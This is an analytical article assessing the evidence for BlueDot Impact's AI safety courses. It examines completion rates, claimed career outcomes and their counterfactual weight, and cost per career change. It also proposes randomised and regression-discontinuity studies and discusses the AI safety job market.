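Large open online courses have much lower completion rates. Jones puts them at typically 2–15% for eight-week courses and 1–8% for 12-week ones. The original study dates from 2012, and he says later research suggests rates fell between then and 2019. By comparison, 36% of BlueDot's participants submitted a project in March 2024 and 50% did in June.

The difference is real, but it doesn't show that BlueDot's format is several times better at keeping people. Anyone can join an open course, often with a couple of clicks, and many join to watch one lecture or see what the course covers. BlueDot's participants have answered several questions in writing, persuaded staff that they have a plan, and set aside two hours a week for a meeting. Most people who would have left an open course in the first week probably never start BlueDot's.

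The completion rate can change a lot depending on the denominator. In summer 2021, about 120 people passed the attendance test, which was 71% of the 168 participants but only 45–47% of everyone who had applied. Even the lower figure favours the course in a comparison with open courses, because applying takes more effort than enrolling. But it also counts rejected applicants as failures, although they had no chance to attend.

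The courses' requirements also differ. People often have to pass quizzes or assignments to complete an open course, whereas they can count towards BlueDot's attendance figures without passing anything. Submitting a project is closer to doing coursework, but BlueDot counts submissions regardless of quality.

University tutorials are a better comparison for the weekly discussions. Jones puts their usual attendance at about 30–60%, with wide variation. BlueDot's attendance was higher, at 67–71% at the end of the learning phase, even though its course didn't count toward a degree and most participants had other full-time commitments. But students may skip tutorials because they can pass the module without them, whereas BlueDot's participants had chosen a course that consists mainly of discussion.

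The most useful comparison would be with similar people who worked through the same reading list alone. BlueDot doesn't have the data for this, at least from 2024, because it let anyone read the material without signing in. Users liked that, but BlueDot couldn't tell how many independent readers finished.

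## What happens to graduates' careers, and how much is due to the course?

BlueDot Impact's most detailed career figures come from its 2022 alignment course. It offered places to 342 people, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, 123 were. BlueDot claims credit for only part of the increase. It says that 85 of the extra 105 people already wanted to work in the field, and that most of the other 20 wouldn't have entered it without the course.

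Nobody has compared these people with similar people who didn't take the course, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### The published results

| Round or date | Result | Who it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | likelihood of an AI safety career up 10% on average | 83 of 168 participants | survey after the course |
| 2022, counted in 2024 | 18 working on AI safety at the start, 123 later | 342 people offered a place | applications, online profiles and a survey |
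| 2025 | around 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | about 5,000 people trained | unpublished |
| 2026 | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | unpublished | unpublished |

After the summer 2021 round, the organisers used a single form to ask participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. The organisers thought asking afterwards was more accurate than using answers from the application form, because applicants may exaggerate their interest to get in. But it relies on memory, and someone who has just enjoyed a two-month course may underestimate how interested they were at the start.

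If the 85 people who didn't respond hadn't changed their plans at all, the average increase for the whole round would be about 5%. It's also unclear whether the 10% means ten percentage points (from 40% to 50%, for example) or a tenth of the original figure (from 40% to 44%). The organisers mentioned participants who had since joined machine learning labs or won scholarships, but didn't count them.

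For the 2022 course, BlueDot Impact counted jobs instead of intentions. It estimated how many people were already working on AI safety at the start from the CVs or LinkedIn profiles, experience and career plans in their applications. In 2024 it searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and it also surveyed alumni that January. It reported that 123 people, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

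This is a much better measure than the 2021 survey, because BlueDot could look people up whether or not they answered. It could still miss people, such as a government employee whose profile doesn't mention AI, or count people it shouldn't, such as someone at a large AI company who writes about safety but spends most of the week on other things. BlueDot hasn't published the rules it used to decide such cases.

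The denominator of 342 is everyone who received an offer, including those who dropped out, which is stricter than counting only people who finished. BlueDot calls the 123 "graduates", but it had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so some of them may have attended only a few sessions or none.

BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, a fundraising document, dates the analysis to May 2024. It gives the rise from 5% to 37% but leaves out the split between the 85 and the 20. A donor who read only this document could easily conclude that the course moved almost a third of its participants into the field.

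### Where does the 25% come from?

BlueDot Impact said on its home page in November 2026 that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't appear to have published what it counts as an impactful role, how many graduates the figure covers, which courses they took or how it found out about their jobs.

The 25% figure may also be old. It already appeared in Longterm Wiki's summary of BlueDot's site, written when the site claimed over 6,000 alumni, and that total has since passed 10,000. The summary says graduates "report" landing these roles, which might mean that BlueDot used a survey, but the word could be the summariser's own.

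If the 25% figure applied to 10,000 people, it would mean 2,500 people. In October 2026, BlueDot's chief executive, Erwan, estimated that two to three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni can't plausibly hold nearly all of those jobs, so the 25% must refer to fewer people or to a wider range of work.

"Graduates" may mean only those who completed a course, while the 10,000 seems to include everyone who started one. "Impactful roles" may include biosecurity jobs, fellowships, or posts at AI companies outside their safety teams. The term could also cover people living on grants from BlueDot Impact, in which case the 25% would partly measure BlueDot's own spending. BlueDot has awarded $12.6 million in grants, partly to people changing career, and hasn't said whether it counts those living on them as having landed a role.

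The 2025 figure is a little easier to interpret. BlueDot Impact said in a job advert that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained, or 20%, worked in high-impact jobs. This counts everyone in such a job at the time, however long they took to get there, so it needn't match the 25%. If about two thirds of the 5,000 had finished their course, a quarter of the finishers would be about 830 people, and others who took longer than six months could make up the rest, but this is only a guess.

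The same advert included a target of placing 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025. There doesn't seem to be a public account of whether BlueDot met it.

In 2026, BlueDot Impact also claimed that hundreds of its graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. This claim is more specific, and an outsider could partly check it on LinkedIn. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind are large companies, and many of their employees don't work on safety.

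### How many would have entered the field anyway?

BlueDot's estimate implies a much smaller effect than a rise from 5% to 37%. If the 85 people who already wanted AI safety careers would all have found one by 2024 without the course, then 103 of the 342 people (30%) would have been working in AI safety anyway, including the 18 who started in the field. The course would then have raised the share from 30% to 36%.

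The 30% is probably a bit too high, since some of the 85 would still have been looking. BlueDot says the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. It doesn't say how much sooner, and starting a month early would be a much smaller effect than starting two years early.

#### Interest before the course

People apply for an alignment course because they are already interested in alignment, so the applicants are a self-selected group. BlueDot's own selection was fairly light, with 76% of applicants accepted in 2022.

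In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) argues that people motivated enough to join a programme without pay are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. The paper's example is MATS, a full-time fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Of the MATS alumni who answered a survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. BlueDot doesn't pay its participants, so everyone who takes its courses is willing to study unpaid, although a few hours a week is much less to give up than months of full-time research.

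Jones found that some people whom BlueDot rejected in 2024 were later working in AI safety or trying to. He checked only a handful, too few to estimate a rate, but BlueDot could do so by checking everyone it rejected in a round. In 2022, 108 of the 450 applicants didn't receive an offer. If 25% of them now worked in AI safety, the 36% among those who received an offer would be much weaker evidence that the course helped than if only 5% did.

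#### The group of 20

BlueDot compared these people's plans from January 2022 with what they did afterwards, and read their survey answers. It concluded that "most" of the 20 wouldn't be working in AI safety without the course, but by the end of the same article it made this claim about all 20.

The group includes both people who intended to do something else and people who hadn't done any career planning. A software engineer who planned to stay in finance and now works on AI safety has clearly changed direction, but an undergraduate with no plans who was curious enough to apply for a course on alignment might well have ended up in the field anyway. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 20 were in each position.

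The figure of 20 could also be too low. Some of the 85 may have claimed to want an AI safety career because they thought it would help their application. The course could have made the difference for them, but BlueDot's method wouldn't count them.

#### Survey answers

BlueDot's account of how the course helped relies on what alumni told it. Someone who has changed career can say when they first heard of an employer or who introduced them to it, but can only guess what they would have done otherwise. They may also overstate the course's role because they are grateful for a free course or want to stay on good terms with an organisation that knows a lot of employers.

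BlueDot hasn't published the survey's response rate. The online search can show that someone who didn't reply has a job in the field, but not why they took it. If people who got little out of the course were less likely to reply, the survey would make the course look more influential than it was.

#### The field's growth

It was also easier to get a job in AI safety in 2024 than in 2022. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and brought the subject far more attention and money. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and BlueDot mentions alumni who took the course before then and went on to test AI systems there.

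Comparing participants before and after the course can't separate its effect from the effect of new jobs, which would also have benefited people with the same interests who had never heard of BlueDot. BlueDot wrote in 2024 that there were now "far more opportunities" for graduates, but took this only as a reason to expect better results from later courses.

### Critics and defenders

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes in the field, including BlueDot, MATS and ARENA. None had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

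She criticises BlueDot for publishing the 25% figure with no definition, denominator or method after raising $35 million. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to BlueDot's 2022 analysis, which has a clear denominator and describes its method. It is odd that BlueDot now promotes a newer figure without either.

Some readers were harsher. One, who works in global health, found the BlueDot example "almost hard to believe" and thought the lack of follow-up across these programmes was close to neglectful. They suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing now.

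BlueDot doesn't appear to have answered in that discussion. The closest to a reply is what Jones wrote about the June 2024 course. He said that a course's real effect was very difficult to measure and that results came slowly, because graduates often needed to learn more before they could contribute much. BlueDot therefore judged its courses by attendance and projects while working on a better measure internally. His point about slow results is reasonable, but it makes six months seem a strange period for a headline figure.

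People from other programmes did reply. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. It also promised to try a comparison group for its next cohort.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, argued that his programme's main aim was to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that whether they would have got there eventually mattered less. BlueDot could make the same argument about the 85. It is a good argument if AI is likely to become dangerous within a few years, because a year's work now may be worth more than a year's work later. But BlueDot would need evidence of how much sooner its course got people into the field, and it hasn't published any.

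He also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for its other big grantees. According to another of its 2025 job adverts, BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. So there may be a better evaluation of BlueDot that applicants and smaller donors can't read.

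Other defenders said programmes can help even when they don't change who enters the field. They can save employers time by finding good candidates, for example, or introduce people who go on to start an organisation together. BlueDot says in its fundraising document that it introduces its best students to experts and shares data with Anthropic, the research centre Constellation and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so that they can look for people to hire. An employer might value this service even if every graduate it hired would have applied anyway.

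Knowing that the programmes work isn't enough for a funder to decide whether another £100,000 would do more good if spent on course places, grants to people changing career, or salaries for senior researchers. One commenter thought measurement was a waste of money because the programmes obviously work, but it could help funders make this comparison.

### The cost of a career change

BlueDot put the cost of its 2022 course at roughly £440 per student. For 342 places, that comes to about £150,000.

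Counting only the group of 20, the course cost about £7,500 for each person who entered the field. If half of them would have entered anyway, the cost doubles to £15,000. Counting all 105 people who entered the field lowers the figure to about £1,430 each, but BlueDot doesn't claim that the course caused all of them to enter.

Later courses cost more. BlueDot Impact reported a cost of £1,200 per student for 2023 and expected this to fall to £550 in 2024. The table shows the effect of those costs if 342 people produced the same results as in 2022.

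| Cost per place | Total | Per added worker (105) | Per person in the group of 20 | If half the 20 would have entered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £440 (2022) | £150,000 | £1,430 | £7,500 | £15,000 |
| £550 (expected for 2024) | £188,000 | £1,790 | £9,400 | £18,800 |
| £1,200 (2023) | £410,000 | £3,910 | £20,500 | £41,000 |

The results may have changed. BlueDot thinks its courses have improved a lot since 2022, which would lower the cost per career change. But it has also expanded far beyond the small group of enthusiasts who applied in its early years, and a smaller share of the larger intake may be ready to change jobs.

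These figures don't include any benefit from speeding up the other 85. If, for illustration, the course brought each of them into the field three months earlier, that would add about 21 years of work, at around £7,100 per year of work if the whole cost were attributed to this speed-up. At one month each, the figure would be about £21,000.

They also leave out the value of participants' time. A professional who values an evening hour at £20 and puts 35 hours into a course has contributed £700 worth of time, more than BlueDot spent per person in 2022.

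Even £15,000 could be good value, since it is close to the smallest of BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, which start at $20,000 and pay for one person's move. But the figure depends heavily on how many people would have entered the field anyway. If the course had changed the direction of only two of the 20, each would have cost about £75,000.

### A study that would settle it

BlueDot could measure a course's effect on careers with a lottery. It would accept its strongest applicants and reject clearly unsuitable ones as usual, then draw lots among the borderline ones. Because chance would decide who got a place, the winners and losers should have about the same skills, interest and contacts at the start. If a larger share of the winners later worked in AI safety, and the gap was too big to be luck, the course would be the reason.

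The study would need about 740 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as BlueDot's 2022 estimate, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. By that estimate, the course accounted for 20 careers out of 342, or about six percentage points, so if 25% of the winners found a suitable role, perhaps 19% of the losers would. If the course had a larger effect, such as a rise from 15% to 25%, about 250 people in each group would be enough.

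BlueDot is one of the few organisations in the field large enough to try this. MATS has 60 scholars in a round and ARENA has 30, so Thomas-Walters thinks most programmes would have to combine their data. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 and began running courses monthly in 2025. It could reach 1,480 applicants in a year by entering about 123 in a lottery each month.

#### Is a lottery fair?

Kidd had several objections to a lottery at MATS. He thinks AGI is only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Experienced researchers volunteer as mentors there, and they want to choose whom they work with. The objection about mentors hardly applies to BlueDot, which pays its facilitators and assigns them a group.

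A lottery wouldn't have to reduce the number of places either. BlueDot already rejects more than half of AGI Strategy applicants, and a lottery would only change how it chose among applicants near the cutoff. It may not judge them very well, since its 2024 grades barely predicted projects or attendance. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher's later assessment of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

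BlueDot could make the lottery easier to accept by promising the losers a place six months later. It could still test its claim about roles within six months, but not make a longer comparison, because both groups would then have taken the course. Thomas-Walters recommends checking whether people are working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision.

#### What could go wrong

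Some people who lost the lottery would study anyway, since BlueDot's readings are public and dozens of local groups teach from them. If a fifth of those who lost got the full benefit of the course this way, the expected difference would shrink from 6 points to 4.8, and the study would need nearly 1,200 people in each group. It would also measure only how much a place with BlueDot adds to what people can already find for themselves.

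BlueDot would have to compare everyone who won the draw, including those who dropped out of the course, with everyone who lost. If it left out the dropouts, it would again be comparing committed people with everyone else.

BlueDot should also publish in advance a definition of which jobs will count. Someone who doesn't know who won the lottery should then decide whether each person's job meets it. LinkedIn would provide much of the information. Paying all 1,480 people $50 to complete a survey would cost $74,000, about 0.1% of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

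A lottery among borderline applicants wouldn't show how much the course helps the strongest ones. A commenter from ML4Good said the main reason to run its courses was the best three participants out of 15, whom a study of people near the cut-off would never include. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar comment that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field on their own, so a programme may change less for them. Both views could be right. The lottery would help BlueDot decide whether to add places, but it wouldn't show whether the whole course is worthwhile.

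#### A cheaper version

Thomas-Walters proposes starting with records that programmes already have. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers compare applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so a clear difference in their later careers would suggest that the programme had an effect.

This would be hard to do with BlueDot's 2024 applications, because staff rarely relied on the total score. BlueDot could still compare accepted and rejected applicants who were graded "neutral". Staff presumably had reasons for preferring the ones they accepted, so the comparison would be biased in the course's favour, but it would be far more informative than no comparison.

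Applicants gave BlueDot their details for an admissions decision, not a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says programmes would need new consent or a documented legal justification to use such details in a study, and should add a consent box to future application forms.

### Are there enough jobs?

A lottery would show whether the course helps its participants get jobs, but not whether the field gains anything. If a graduate takes a post that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled, AI safety has no more workers than it would have had anyway.

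Thomas-Walters says none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. She suggests asking hiring managers who else they shortlisted and what they would have done if the person they hired hadn't applied.

There are many junior applicants for AI safety jobs. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, which is about as many as Erwan estimates work full-time in the whole field. Some fellows already have jobs or will do a second fellowship, but anyone hoping to go straight from a 30-hour course to a research post will be competing with people who have spent months doing research.

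MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even where they had the money to hire them. They therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision, and preferred candidates they or a trusted colleague had worked with. A course with a few hours of discussion a week can't give participants a reference from someone who has worked with them.

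AI is making it harder for beginners to find technical work. Some interviewees said senior engineers got much better results from AI coding tools because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors accepted. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

Hiring managers in research, policy and communications told BlueDot Impact much the same for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They wanted people who had a strong record, could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks. Years of experience in AI safety weren't essential, since few people have them.

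Employers' views suggest that the course can help someone who already has a valuable skill but lacks knowledge of the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 leaders of AI safety organisations named useful ways to prepare for a job, and BlueDot's courses came first. 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* adds that, except for technical research jobs, several of them thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough knowledge of AI for people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience.

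This survey is the best evidence that employers take the course seriously, because its respondents are the people who hire. But leaders asked for a recommendation tend to name the course they have heard of, and BlueDot's is the largest. The survey also doesn't show how often employers chose a candidate because they had taken the course.

BlueDot Impact's ambitions depend on many more jobs appearing. In 2025, it said it wanted to place more than 4,000 people in high-impact AI safety work by 2027, which is more than the whole field employed in October 2026. Its hope of 100,000 workers by 2030 would require the field to grow at least thirtyfold in about four years. Courses can't achieve that alone, because people also have to create organisations, raise money and supervise staff.

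BlueDot now offers grants to people starting projects, so some graduates may create jobs rather than compete for existing ones. One founder who hires ten people could matter more than ten graduates who compete for existing posts, but in a count of people in "impactful roles", the founder would add no more than a new junior analyst.

### Results for mid-career people

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published separate results for people who were already established in another career. Its 2022 analysis gives one total for everyone, and the 25% covers all "graduates". Students, PhD researchers and people with 15 years' experience could have very different results.

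Employers' comments about experience are encouraging for professionals. MATS Research found that governance organisations especially needed people who had worked in government and understood how agencies make policy, which is hard to learn from reading. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* says the field also needs people from operations, event planning, marketing and journalism. It suggests that professionals look for the AI safety version of their current job before trying something completely different.

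Moving into AI safety can still be difficult. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, consulting and technology. All of them had changed careers before, and they called this the most complicated change they had made. The group is too small to show how often such moves succeed.

Pay is one obstacle, because the employers BlueDot interviewed mostly had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. Newcomers may also worry about fitting into a field with its own social circle. One planned topic at BlueDot's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event about operations and similar jobs, was whether a person is "EA-fluent enough", meaning familiar enough with effective altruism.

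A professional can do well on the course and reasonably decide to stay in their current job. An official who uses the course to write better AI policy in the same department may have as much effect as someone who moves to a charity. BlueDot's 2022 search could have found this official if AI safety had become most of their job, but probably not if it took up one day a week.

BlueDot could group the 342 people by years of experience and report how many in each group changed jobs, since applicants in 2022 sent a CV or LinkedIn profile. Until it does, a manager in their forties can't tell whether the 36% includes many people like them or mostly students starting their first job.
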